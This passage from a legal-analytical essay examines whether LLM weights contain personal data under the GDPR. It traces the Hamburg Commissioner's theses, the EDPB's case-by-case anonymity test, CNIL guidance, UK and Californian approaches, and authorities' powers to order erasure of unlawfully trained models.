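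He tried this on GPT-4o, in German, with the birthday of the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. At temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, the model gave 9, 14 and 3 October 1987. When he asked for the "date of birth" instead of the "birthday", it gave 11 October. He concluded that the model had the month and year but not the day. But when he asked about "Maximilian Schrems", it gave 11 October with a fairly high probability, which suggests that it associated the full name with a day. The test does not show whether any of these dates is correct, since a model can consistently associate a name with the wrong date.

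This test is small and informal. A model can also give a stable answer by guessing well, so the test would need the comparison with unseen cases that researchers use for memorised text. It still shows why a general answer is unlikely to work, because the same model can hold part of a fact about someone, and more of it under one form of the person's name than another.

Nolte and colleagues looked for evidence in the weights themselves. They took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". They then used MEMIT, a method that edits selected weights to change a particular fact, to change the completion to "Macron". An unrelated output about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. But a differently worded prompt about the president still produced "Trump".

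They take this as proof that the model stores personal data. The experiment shows at least that particular weights affect the model's output of a particular fact about a person, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that nobody can make targeted changes to the parameters without putting the whole model at risk. But the experiment concerned one of the most famous people in the world, so it is not evidence that GPT-J holds anything about a private individual whose name appeared once in the training data.

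The paper supports its statement about parameters with research by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the chatbot mentioned the bridge even when the user hadn't. The Commissioner cites this as an example of how an adjustment can disrupt a model. Rosenthal cites Anthropic's work for the opposite purpose, because it shows that researchers can find associations with specific things inside a model. There is no obvious technical reason why they could never find associations with a specific person.

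### The missing key

The Hamburg paper rejects some critics' comparison of a model to encrypted data, which remains personal data for anyone who can decrypt it. Encryption matches every plaintext with exactly one ciphertext, so the right key restores the original in full. Training has no such key, and nobody can completely reconstruct the training data from the model.

This is correct as a description of the technology, and the limits on a model's capacity support it. But the legal question is whether the model contains information about a person, which it can do without containing everything. If a fire destroys 99 of the 100 files in a cabinet, the remaining file is still about a person. On the blog datenrecht.ch, David Vasella also questioned the weight the paper gives to difficulty of access. Encrypted data in a secure environment may be at least as hard for outsiders to attack as an LLM,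 yet nobody concludes from this that the data isn't personal.

Rosenthal argues that the prompt does serve as a key. A question about Trump's birthday turns unreadable weights into a readable statement about an identifiable man, even though it does not restore the training texts. He therefore treats the prompt as one of the "means reasonably likely to be used" under Recital 26, and considers who would enter it.

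His answer depends on the user, because he reads the CJEU's case law as taking a "relative" approach, under which the same information can be personal data for one party and not for another, depending on their means of identification and their interest in using them. A company that uses an LLM only to tidy up its product descriptions has no reason to ask about anyone, so for that company the model contains no personal data. For the operator of a public chatbot, the model does contain personal data, at least about public figures, because users will certainly ask about them. On this view, a developer with no interest in the data itself still discloses personal data if it passes the model to someone who is likely to prompt it for such data.

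This explains more than the Hamburg thesis, but it gives private individuals little protection. Rosenthal says a chatbot operator could claim its model contains no personal data about them until it turns out that users do ask about them. He also says someone like Brandvold would have to show that such prompts are likely and that the model holds the disputed information. She has neither the operator's logs nor its tools. Pesch's response to a consultation by Germany's federal data protection commissioner, *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025), puts the burden on providers and users of models, because the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance.

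The two also differ on how likely it is that a model contains any personal data at all. Rosenthal multiplies the probability that someone will enter a suitable prompt by the probability that the information is really in the model, and expects the result to be low for any particular person. Suppose the probabilities are 10% and 20%:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%

But a general-purpose model has learned from texts about millions of people. If just 200 of them each have a 2% chance, and the cases are independent, the chance that the model yields personal data about at least one is:

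1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98, or 98%

These figures are invented, but they show that the risk for each person can be low even if, as Pesch concludes, it is highly likely or even certain that some people can be identified from a public general-purpose model. The low figure matters for Brandvold's request to erase her own data, and the high one for an authority asking whether the GDPR applies to the model at all.

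### Disproportionate effort and unlawful means

The fallback argument relies on *Breyer* (C-582/14), a CJEU judgment of 2016. German government websites recorded visitors' IP addresses, but the government could not identify visitors from the addresses alone. The court held that the addresses were personal data if the government had legal means of identifying the visitor with information from the internet provider. It excluded means that the law prohibits or that take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

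According to the Hamburg Commissioner, extraction from an LLM may fail on both counts. It usually takes a targeted attack, which requires expertise that an average user lacks. To find out whether an output is real training data, the attacker must compare it with the training set, which developers rarely publish in full. Developers also respond to known attacks with new safeguards, and the Commissioner does not rule out that deliberately overcoming these is an offence under section 202a of the German Criminal Code, which covers unauthorised access to protected data.

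The 2023 attack on ChatGPT by Nasr and colleagues already posed a problem for this argument, because the queries cost only about 200 dollars. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reported that the attack yielded 10,000 examples of identifiable data, but the researchers were counting memorised passages, not all of which identify anyone. The Commissioner replies in a footnote that the 200 dollars covered only the queries, not the researchers' expertise, time and pay, or the comparison of the results with nine terabytes of text.

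The correction is fair about what the study cost, but even if the total had been 100,000 dollars, each passage would have cost ten dollars. The researchers needed the nine terabytes to prove that the text came from training data. Someone who gets a phone number out of a chatbot can check it by calling. A stranger asking about Brandvold may simply believe the answer, which is personal data even if it is wrong.

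Rosenthal and Pesch both object to the focus on attacks, because an ordinary question is often enough to make a model output personal data. Pesch gives the example of a prompt beginning "Wer ist…" ("Who is…"). The Hamburg paper also says that extraction occasionally happens with fine-tuned models, whereas Pesch says researchers have extracted training data, including personal data, from all the relevant models before any fine-tuning.

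Later measurements have further weakened the claim about effort. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test it without paying for queries or breaking into a protected system, and researchers extracted long passages of a novel from two commercial chatbots without bypassing any safeguards. But the near-zero results of Luo and colleagues for email addresses and phone numbers suggest that a bestselling novel is much easier to extract than a private person's details. For people who appear rarely in the training data, the Commissioner may well be right that extraction is seldom practical. That supports a finding about those people and a particular model, but not the thesis that no LLM contains personal data.

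### Who answers for the output

If the model is outside the GDPR, responsibility for what it produces falls on whoever runs the system. Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm, of the law firm Morrison Foerster (MoFo), discuss the consequences in an article that MoFo (2024) summarises. They note that the Hamburg paper makes those who deploy a chatbot responsible for their prompts and the resulting output. If the law also treated consumers as controllers of their own chats, it would shift all the GDPR's duties onto them. An EDPB task force considers such a transfer of risk unfair under the GDPR, and Moerel and Storm agree.

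In October 2024, Moerel and Storm (2024) returned to the Hamburg and Danish position in *Do LLMs 'store' personal data?*, and answered the title's question in the subtitle, "This is asking the wrong question". Rosenthal had said much the same in July, arguing that data protection law imposes duties on people and organisations for what they do, and never on objects. A company that trains a model, one that hosts it and one that uses it can therefore have different duties even though they all have the same file.

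That helps to divide responsibility for ordinary use, but it does not settle whether the model stores personal data. If Brandvold wants a developer to remove her data from the weights, someone has to decide whether the weights hold any. Nolte and colleagues suspect that the Hamburg and Danish authorities denied that models hold personal data because they feared the consequences, since developers would find it extremely hard to honour requests for access or erasure. On datenrecht.ch, Vasella similarly wondered whether fear of a de facto ban on LLMs had inspired the theses, and suggested that exceptions to the law would be a better solution. Difficulty in complying is a reason to adapt the remedy or change the law, but it is not evidence about what a model contains.

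### Hamburg's position since December 2024

The Hamburg Commissioner helped draft the EDPB's opinion of December 2024, which calls for a case-by-case assessment. HmbBfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), the Commissioner's annual report for 2025, states that the opinion replaces the "Hamburg theses" and that the Commissioner now applies the EDPB's requirements.

The Commissioner may have gone further in court. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne heard an urgent application by a consumer organisation to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and invited the Commissioner to give an expert view. Pesch reports, based on two independent sources, that at this hearing the Commissioner expressly gave up the view that LLMs store no personal data. The HmbBfDI's own account of the hearing does not mention this. It deals mainly with whether Meta had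 a legal basis for using old posts, on which the court rejected the Commissioner's arguments, and ends with the complaint that the data of millions of users has irrevocably flowed into the model. That complaint seems to conflict with the first thesis, but it may only mean that Meta can no longer undo the training.

Thomas Fuchs, who heads the authority, has presented the change as a shift in emphasis. In *Vom Stillstand zum Brückenschlag*, Fuchs (2025) welcomes the EDPB's opinion for moving the debate from the legal nature of models to the regulation of systems in use. He wants authorities to focus on controlling inputs and outputs, which was also the practical aim of the 2024 paper. But he now writes of systems built on "non-anonymous models", a category that could not exist if no LLM contained personal data.

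In the third thesis, in 2024, the Hamburg Commissioner told companies that a developer's unlawful training of a model was not their concern. The Commissioner now reports that they must be able to show they have considered whether the model is lawful, and in particular whether an authority or court has found that its developer broke the law in training it. The Commissioner doubts that companies can do this properly for large language models, because the training data generally comes from the open internet and nobody can fully document it.

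## The European test for an anonymous model

The EDPB opinion that replaced the Hamburg theses began with a request from the data protection authority of Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters. The authority made the request on 4 September 2024 under a GDPR procedure that lets any national authority ask the EDPB for an opinion on a matter of general application. It pointed out that the national authorities had no harmonised position on AI models. The EDPB normally has eight weeks to answer, but its chair added the six weeks allowed for complex matters, and the EDPB adopted the opinion on 17 December.

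Ireland's first question was whether a finished model trained on personal data falls outside the legal definition of personal data "in all cases". The Hamburg Commissioner would have answered yes, but the EDPB said no and told authorities to assess each model separately. Ireland's other questions concerned the legal basis for training and using models, and the consequences of unlawful training. The opinion is addressed to the authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it in their investigations. It does not classify any particular product.

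### Data "absorbed" in the parameters

The EDPB's central claim, in paragraph 31, is that information about people in a model's training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, "represented through mathematical objects", even if nobody designed the model to produce it. The parameters may look nothing like the original data and still retain that information. If someone can extract it by means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous.

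This test avoids the weakness in Hamburg's argument about tokens because it depends on what someone can obtain from all the parameters together. It also avoids the opposite error of treating every name in the training data as stored in the model. The EDPB cites the research on extraction only as evidence that people can get personal data out of some models, sometimes by accident.

The test depends on what someone could obtain, so a model can fail it before anyone has obtained anything. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that has memorised a patient's medical records but never output them. On one view, memorising the records is already processing and needs a legal basis. On another, it is a risk that hasn't yet materialised, like a database that nobody has broken into, and the developer's main duty is to prevent disclosure. KC and colleagues take a middle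 position, under which memorisation needs a legal justification but the harm grows as the information becomes easier to reach or moves into a different context.

The EDPB gives two examples of models that can never be anonymous. One is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice in order to imitate it. The other is any model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training. The second example could rule out most well-known general-purpose chatbots as anonymous without any further test, because developers train them to answer factual questions, many of which are about people. The EDPB does not say whether this makes a chatbot "designed" to give out personal data, and the rest of its analysis deals with models that lack such a purpose.

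### The two-part test

For those other models, paragraph 43 sets two conditions:

1. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant.
2. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant.

Direct extraction means extracting data from the model itself, with little or no use of its usual query interface. It includes methods that succeed only with some probability. Both conditions must hold "for any data subject", so a model fails the test even if it protects nearly everyone in its training data.

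The word "insignificant" comes from *Breyer*, the case about visitors' IP addresses, and the opinion attaches no number to it. It also leaves open what an authority should count. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 gets a certain person's home address out of a chatbot. For a user who asks once, the chance is 0.001%. For someone whose program sends the prompt 100,000 times, it is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

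If sending the prompts is cheap, the second figure better indicates what a determined person can do. For accidental disclosure, the relevant number might be the total number of queries users send over the life of the product. Two authorities that agree on every measurement could therefore still disagree about whether the model is anonymous.

The EDPB lists the factors that determine which means are reasonably likely to be used. They include the cost, time and technology named in Recital 26, the characteristics of the training data and the model, how the developer releases the model, and the extra information an attacker would need. Authorities must also consider the means available to people who were never supposed to have access. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers must therefore allow for a leak or an unplanned reuse. An authority may still require less testing of an internal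 model than of a public one.

Further detail is in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation that covers all kinds of data. Several points in it weaken arguments that developers have used:

- A legal ban on a method of identification normally rules that method out, but not if there is evidence that people are likely to ignore the ban. Hamburg's suggestion that extraction may be a crime is therefore not enough on its own.
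- A ban in a contract does not count as a legal ban. Terms of service that forbid extraction can only support technical measures.
- An attacker's supposed lack of motivation deserves little weight, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and people also identify others by accident.
- Most known techniques are becoming cheaper and easier to use, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost further.

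### What the developer has to show

A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to be able to prove it. The EDPB says an authority can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle if it cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model. The authority does not have to extract anyone's data first. The opinion lists evidence that an authority may examine, but no item is compulsory or conclusive.

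| Stage | Evidence that supports a claim of anonymity |
|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Steps to avoid or limit personal data, with the web addresses of the sources and the measures taken for each |
| Preparing the data | Filtering, and replacing names with codes, or reasons for not doing so |
| Training | Methods that discourage the model from fitting individual examples too closely, such as differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one record |
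| Outputs | Measures that make personal data less likely to appear in answers, though they may do nothing against direct extraction |
| Testing | Who tested the model, when and how, with results for the main known attacks |
| Overall risk | The ratio of training data to parameters, a risk assessment and any advice from the company's data protection officer |

Passing a test proves only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. Cooper and colleagues found, for example, that a test requiring exact matches can miss text from books that a slightly looser test recovers.

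France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has turned the opinion into a working method, published in French in July 2025 and in English as *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). A developer first looks for warning signs, such as names and exact dates of birth in the training data, unusual records, duplicates, many parameters for the amount of data, or published attacks on similar models. One sign can be enough to require attack tests, but finding none does not prove that the tests are unnecessary. An organisation that trains a large language model on unmodified text from the internet must run them.

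The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. Once an attack succeeds, the developer may stop and assume that every type of data in the training set is equally easy to extract, or continue testing to find out which types are at risk. The choice affects what the developer has to do next, since a model that leaks medical files needs different safeguards from one that leaks public web pages.

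None of this shows whether a correct answer about someone came from that person's data or was a good guess. Under the 2026 draft, an inference from a dataset counts against anonymity only if it concerns an identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. To check for that dependence, the EDPB suggests training one model on the full dataset and another on the same dataset without the page about Brandvold, then asking both about her. If only the first model connects her with drink-driving, the connection comes from her data. If both do so equally readily, they are applying what they learned about other drivers.

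In principle this is a better test than looking for exact strings, because it also covers paraphrases. But nobody will retrain a model with hundreds of billions of parameters to check one page, so developers will have to rely on substitutes, such as swapping in another name or comparing the result with text the model cannot have seen. If the better methods are impossible, the EDPB also lets the assessor show that the inference could have come from general knowledge.

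### Whose means of identification count

The opinion refers to means available to the controller "or another person", but does not settle whose ability to identify people matters for a particular company. The CJEU addressed this question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not match the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

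Data treated in this way is pseudonymised, meaning that connecting it to a person requires separate information, such as the list of codes. According to *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026), the court held that such data is not automatically personal for every recipient. The SRB still had to inform people about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected the comments and could identify who had written them.

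The ruling supports Rosenthal's "relative" approach to personal data, but a company that passes data on must still consider what happens next. In the 2026 draft, the EDPB reads the judgment to mean that data is personal for the transfer and for the recipient if a company is reasonably likely to transfer it and nobody can rule out that the recipient could identify someone by reasonable means. On this reading, the data also becomes indirectly personal for the company that transfers it. A cloud provider that stores a model for a developer has to adopt the developer's perspective too, so it cannot treat the file as anonymous merely because it never looks inside.

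The relative approach helps less with language models than with coded records. Deloitte lacked the list that connected codes to names, but a language model that links Brandvold's name to her offence contains the name, so anyone who can type it has what they need to find the offence. Even Rosenthal's company, which uses a model only to tidy up its product descriptions, is in a weaker position under the draft, because the EDPB gives so little weight to lack of motivation and asking a question takes almost no effort.

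### Three models under the test

If an open-weight model recites a prominent politician's biography when someone types the politician's name, it fails the second condition, because an ordinary question is a means that people are certain to use. Publishing the weights makes the condition harder to meet, since the developer must allow for the abilities of everyone who might download them. In *OC v Commission*, a 2024 case about a press release, the CJEU took account of what investigative journalists could find out, because the release was meant for journalists.

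In the draft, the EDPB uses "general knowledge" for generalisations, such as "Green is a popular colour", from which someone might guess that a man called Connor likes green. The developer might argue that the politician's career is also general knowledge, but a politician's date of birth is a fact about one person, and the GDPR has no general exception for facts that are already public.

Putting the same model behind an output filter that blocks biographies does not make it anonymous, because the weights are unchanged and the EDPB requires authorities to consider direct access to them. But a customer who can only use the filtered system might not be processing personal data from the model. The CNIL accepts that strong enough measures around a model can take the *use* of a system outside the GDPR, while the model itself stays within it. It always requires attack tests on the system in such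 cases, and recommends giving customers enough documentation to check the claim that their use falls outside the GDPR.

One of the CNIL's conditions is that no user, even a malicious one, can access the model directly or recover it by reasonable means. A careful operator can meet this condition if it covers only access through the system. If it covers access by any route, no system built on an open-weight model can meet it, because a user who identifies the model can download a copy. The heading above the condition mentions recovery "from interactions with the system", which favours the narrower reading. Even on that reading, the filter has to stop paraphrases as well as exact text, and Ahmed and colleagues showed that commercial safeguards do not always stop even long near-exact passages.

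The third model is small. Suppose a hospital trains a model with one million parameters on the pseudonymised records of 2,000 patients, to predict who will need to be readmitted. It produces only a risk score, so nobody can ask it for a biography. This is the best candidate for anonymity of the three, but its size does not settle the matter. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in small language models, a model of this size could store:

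1,000,000 × 3.6 bits = 3.6 million bits, or 450 kilobytes

At 100 bytes each, the 2,000 records take up 200 kilobytes. A predictive model may store information less efficiently, but the calculation shows why the EDPB asks for the ratio of training data to parameters rather than the size of the model.

The realistic attack on such a model is membership inference. Someone who already knows a patient's details could use it to learn that the patient was in the training set and so was treated at the hospital. The CNIL discusses a similar model that predicts lung cancer from patients' location, history and habits. Some areas have few patients in the data, and the CNIL considers this alone enough to require attack tests.

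If the tests find no significant leak, the hospital can treat its model as anonymous. If they find a leak that only people who know the codes or the patients could exploit, an independent research institute may still be able to treat its copy as anonymous under *EDPS v SRB*, provided the institute has no such knowledge and is unlikely to pass the model on. The hospital could not, because it has the codes.

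The result would change if the hospital started from a large language model and fine-tuned it on medical reports. In the CNIL's example, simple queries extract personal data from the public text first used to train the model, but not from the reports. Replacing the patients' names does not protect the people in the public text, so the hospital's model is not anonymous, however well the patients' data is protected.

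### One exposed person, better attacks and false statements

A general-purpose model is very unlikely to pass the test because the test covers "any data subject", and Pesch concluded that a user can almost certainly identify somebody from such a model. A single politician's biography then brings the whole file under the GDPR, including the parts unrelated to any person. The 2026 draft confirms this for data in general. If a dataset mixes personal and anonymous data and its holder doesn't treat them separately, the EDPB regards the whole dataset as containing personal data. Nobody can yet separate a model's weights this way, so the largest models will usually fail the test even though each is assessed case by case.

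A more lenient rule would leave people unprotected, however. If a model had to be safe for only 99.9% of 10 million people, 10,000 could have their data exposed without any rights against whoever holds the file. Where the GDPR applies, the holder needs a legal basis and has duties, but the model is not illegal for that reason alone. The CNIL assesses each type of data separately, which allows these requirements to reflect the actual risk. This approach is reasonable for security measures but works less well for erasure, because a developer that knows its model holds one politician's data still doesn't know whether it holds Brandvold's.

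The draft also limits what counts as an exposure. In one example, someone uses a dataset to estimate the salaries of all an organisation's employees. Only one estimate is accurate, and there is no way to tell which, so the EDPB concludes that nobody has been identified. This gives some support to Hamburg's point that an attacker must be able to tell real data from invented data. A model that produces a thousand phone numbers, only one of them real, may pass the test for that reason, unless the attacker can easily call them all.

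A second complaint is that a new attack can end a model's anonymity, however thoroughly the developer tested it before release. In the EDPB's view, the data then becomes personal again, and the controller is responsible for what it does with the data from then on. Thousands of businesses with copies of the model could suddenly become controllers, many without knowing it.

The EDPB recommends safety margins and regular reassessment. According to the CNIL, a developer may escape liability if its original analysis was sound and well documented, the change in technology was unforeseeable, and it responds properly. It must record the breach, notify the CNIL within 72 hours if people are at risk, and tell those people if the risk is high. Depending on how serious the incident is, the CNIL may require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers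 can do all of this, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies, so the safety margin before release matters much more.

A false statement about a person counts against a model's anonymity only if it draws on that person's data, which the comparison between D and D′ helps to establish. The EDPB accepts that false statements can be personal data, and chatbots can invent something about almost anyone, so no chatbot could be anonymous if every false statement counted. If a model that has never seen a page about Brandvold invents a fraud conviction for her, its answer is personal data, but it is no evidence that the weights hold any. If the model learned from the page about drink-driving and garbled the offence, the link between her name and a conviction does come from her data, so the answer counts against the model's anonymity.

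The opinion's wording does not fit this distinction perfectly. In paragraph 38 the EDPB asks for evidence that no output relates to people whose data was used in training. Read literally, this would cover an invented statement about anyone in the training set. The test in paragraph 43 is narrower because it concerns obtaining "such personal data", and the 2026 draft supports the narrower reading. Under either reading, the chatbot's operator remains responsible for a false answer once the system has produced it.

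### Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definition of personal data after it left the EU, but EDPB opinions do not bind its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In its December 2024 response to a consultation on generative AI, the ICO rejected the argument that models fall outside data protection law because they do not "store" personal data. It cited its 2020 guidance that AI models can contain such data. It added that generative models may embed training data in a retrievable form, which may matter particularly for openly available models, and that more research is needed to understand when this happens. This is close to the EDPB's view, but the ICO did not set out a comparable test for models.

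Under the "motivated intruder" test in the ICO's general guidance on anonymisation, the question is whether a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone would succeed with ordinary resources, without specialist skills and without breaking the law. The EDPB's list of people who may be relevant includes cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies. An extraction method that requires expert knowledge could therefore count against a model's anonymity in the EU but not in the UK, at least until someone turns it into a program that anyone can run.

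In California, a statute addresses the question. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to state that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This rules out a general argument like Hamburg's. But because the wording refers to systems and what they can output, a company might argue that it doesn't cover a product with a reliable filter, even though the weights are unchanged.

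The Californian statute also excludes much of the information that chatbots can produce about people. Its definition of personal information leaves out information lawfully made available from government records, and information that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made public. If Brandvold lived in California and the model had been trained on public court records of her offence, she would probably have no claim under this statute. Her conviction is personal data under the GDPR wherever the developer found it.

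### The definition of personal data in the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 could have changed the result for developers. It would have written the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data and taken it further than the EDPB does. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify anyone, even if a later recipient could. The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a collection of member states' comments from March, contains wording to this effect. Under that wording, passing information to third parties who can identify someone makes it personal data "only for" a limited group.

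Under the EDPB's reading of *EDPS v SRB*, by contrast, whether data is anonymous for the organisation that passes it on also depends on whether recipients are likely to be able to identify people. The difference would matter most for a company that publishes a model fine-tuned on coded records but has no access to the codes. Had only its own abilities counted, it could have treated the weights as anonymous in its own hands and left the consequences to any downloader who could identify people. A developer whose model gives out names in response to ordinary questions would have gained little, because it can ask those questions itself.

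The member states' draft of 20 February 2026 had already dropped the proposal's new definition, according to the IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. A compromise of 3 September left the general definition alone but added a narrower rule, under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). White reports that the position the member states agreed on 21 October keeps the existing definition and includes an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation.

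If the final law includes a rule of this kind, it will help the research institute that receives the hospital's small model much more than the publisher of a general-purpose chatbot. The European Parliament has yet to agree its position. The anonymisation guidelines are also still a draft, and the EDPB may still change their passages on recipients, motivation and inference. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

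## What data protection authorities can order when a model was trained unlawfully

Under the GDPR, training a model and later running it can each be lawful or unlawful. Whether the model passes the EDPB's anonymity test does not determine whether its training was lawful. For example, a developer may have trained an anonymous model on a database it had no right to copy. If the training was unlawful, an authority can fine the developer, but it also has to decide what to do with the dataset and the model.

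The last part of EDPB Opinion 28/2024 addresses unlawful training only where the developer had no legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR for using personal data. OpenAI and Meta both rely on "legitimate interests". To use this basis, a company must have a lawful and specific interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights and interests of the people whose data it uses must not override that interest.

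### Erasure on request and corrective orders

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people require a controller to erase their personal data on certain grounds. The two most useful to Ilse Brandvold would be that the controller processed her data unlawfully, or that she has objected to the processing and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims.

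The right to erasure is easy to apply to a training dataset, because the developer can search for Brandvold's name and delete the page. It covers the weights only if they hold her data. The HmbBfDI concluded in 2024 that a model's weights hold no personal data, so nobody could use the right against a model. The EDPB encourages developers to offer more than Article 17 requires. For example, a developer could let people report that a model has memorised their data and explain how to reproduce the output, so that the developer can test unlearning methods on real cases. An authority can count such measures in the developer's favour when it assesses legitimate interests.

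Article 58(2) lists the corrective powers of supervisory authorities. The most relevant for AI models are:

- ordering a controller to comply with a person's request
- ordering it to bring its processing into line with the GDPR, in a specified way and by a deadline
- restricting or banning processing, temporarily or permanently
- ordering the erasure of personal data
- imposing a fine, which for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

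The EDPB relies on its own 2021 opinion and a March 2024 CJEU judgment for its position that data protection authorities can order erasure without a request.

Article 58 of the GDPR lets authorities order the erasure of personal data but does not mention models. If a model's weights contain personal data, an authority can use this power against them directly. If they don't, an order to erase the model needs another basis, such as the power to order that processing be brought into line with the law. A developer could object that the training is over and that erasing a model without personal data doesn't bring any processing into line with the law. The authority could reply that the model is the product of the breach and that the developer would keep benefiting from the breach if the model were not erased. The EDPB assumes that authorities can order a model's erasure but doesn't say which part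 of Article 58 allows it.

### When an order can reach the model

Paragraph 114 of the opinion says that an authority that finds an infringement may, for example, impose a fine, temporarily limit processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. "Where this is not possible", the authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate.

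The company that scraped a database of court records can easily find the records in its dataset and delete them. Read literally, the passage then gives the authority no reason to go further, even though the deletion leaves the model's weights unchanged. On a broader reading, "this" means remedying the unlawful training, which deleting the records may fail to do. The broader reading fits the passage better, since its stated aim is to "remediate the unlawfulness of the initial processing". The EDPB also presents the measures only as examples.

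Paragraph 116 lists factors that an authority may consider in deciding whether a measure is appropriate, necessary and proportionate:

- the risks to the people whose data the developer used
- the gravity of the infringement
- the technical and financial feasibility of the measure
- the volume of personal data involved

The authority may also take account of what the developer can do to put things right, such as retraining the model.

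These factors can point in different directions. Suppose the court database contains 50,000 records of 1,000 tokens each, and the whole training set contains 15 trillion tokens:

50,000 × 1,000 = 50 million tokens

50 million ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.0003%

The EDPB does not say whether "volume" means the number of people affected or their share of the dataset. Data on 50,000 people with criminal records is a serious matter, but it sounds trivial when described as 0.0003% of the training set. The risk factor favours strong action because people can lose their jobs if their convictions leak. The feasibility factor favours restraint because the company would have to repeat an expensive training run to remove a tiny part of its data.

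Taking feasibility into account also favours the largest developers. A hospital can retrain a small model cheaply, so an order to erase it is easy to justify. The more a developer has spent on a model, the harder it is to justify erasing it as proportionate, even if the model exposes far more people. An authority could reduce this advantage by setting a deadline for erasing the old weights that gives the developer time to train a replacement on lawful data.

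National law may impose further consequences. The EDPB mentions an Italian rule that data processed in breach of data protection law cannot be used. Even without an erasure order, this rule might bar a company from using a model whose weights hold such data, but it is hard to see how it could apply to weights that hold none.

### When the model still holds personal data

The EDPB answered Ireland's question about the consequences of unlawful training with three scenarios.

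In the first scenario, the developer runs its own model, which retains personal data. An order to delete the unlawfully processed data would prevent the developer from using it later. Without such an order, the EDPB does not treat the later use as automatically unlawful. The authority must assess whether training and use serve separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal basis for one affects the other. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to run its chatbot, the unlawful training counts against it, for example because people whose court records it scraped would not expect this use. The authority could then stop the chatbot because it lacks its own legal basis, without ordering the developer to erase the weights.

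In the second scenario, another company uses the same model, such as a recruitment agency that licenses it to summarise job applications. The agency is responsible for its own processing and must be able to show that it checked whether the model was trained unlawfully. The EDPB expects the agency to consider where the training data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough if the agency's use creates greater risks for the people in the training data. Filters that the agency cannot bypass count in its favour.

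The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare that their systems comply with EU data protection law. An authority may take this declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive, because the provider is assessing its own system.

If a developer has to erase personal data from a model, Article 19 of the GDPR may require it to tell everyone it gave the model to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This exception matters most for open-weight models, since the publisher usually doesn't know who has downloaded a copy.

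### Anonymising a model after unlawful training

In the third scenario, the developer trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone uses it to process other personal data. If using the model then involves no personal data from training, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to that use and that the unlawful training should not affect it. The GDPR does apply to personal data that users later type into the system, but the unlawful training does not make processing that data unlawful.

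The developer has to prove, with documents and test results, that the model passes the anonymity test. A company that sells a chatbot for a year before anonymising the model cannot use the later anonymity to excuse that year. Anonymising the model also involves processing personal data, so an authority can examine it.

One objection is that this rewards the developer, who breaks the law but keeps the abilities the model gained from the data and removes only the traces of individuals. The EDPB answers that an authority can still act against the training itself, and refers back to the measures in paragraph 114, which include erasing the model. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that unlawful training should not affect the operation of an anonymous model, since erasing the model would end its operation.

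The two statements are compatible if an anonymous model can stay in use until an authority orders otherwise. Such an order would be hard to justify, because risk is one of the factors in the proportionality assessment, and a model poses little further risk to the people in the training set once nobody can extract personal data from it. The developer could expect a fine but would probably keep the model.

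Few developers of large chatbots can use this route, because a model that exposes even one person in its training data fails the test. Developers of general-purpose models would more often have to defend their models as still holding personal data. The route suits small models with a narrow purpose, such as a hospital's system for predicting readmissions.

### Italy and OpenAI

European authorities and courts have dealt with several well-known AI products since 2023, but none of the measures in the table expressly required a developer to change or erase weights.

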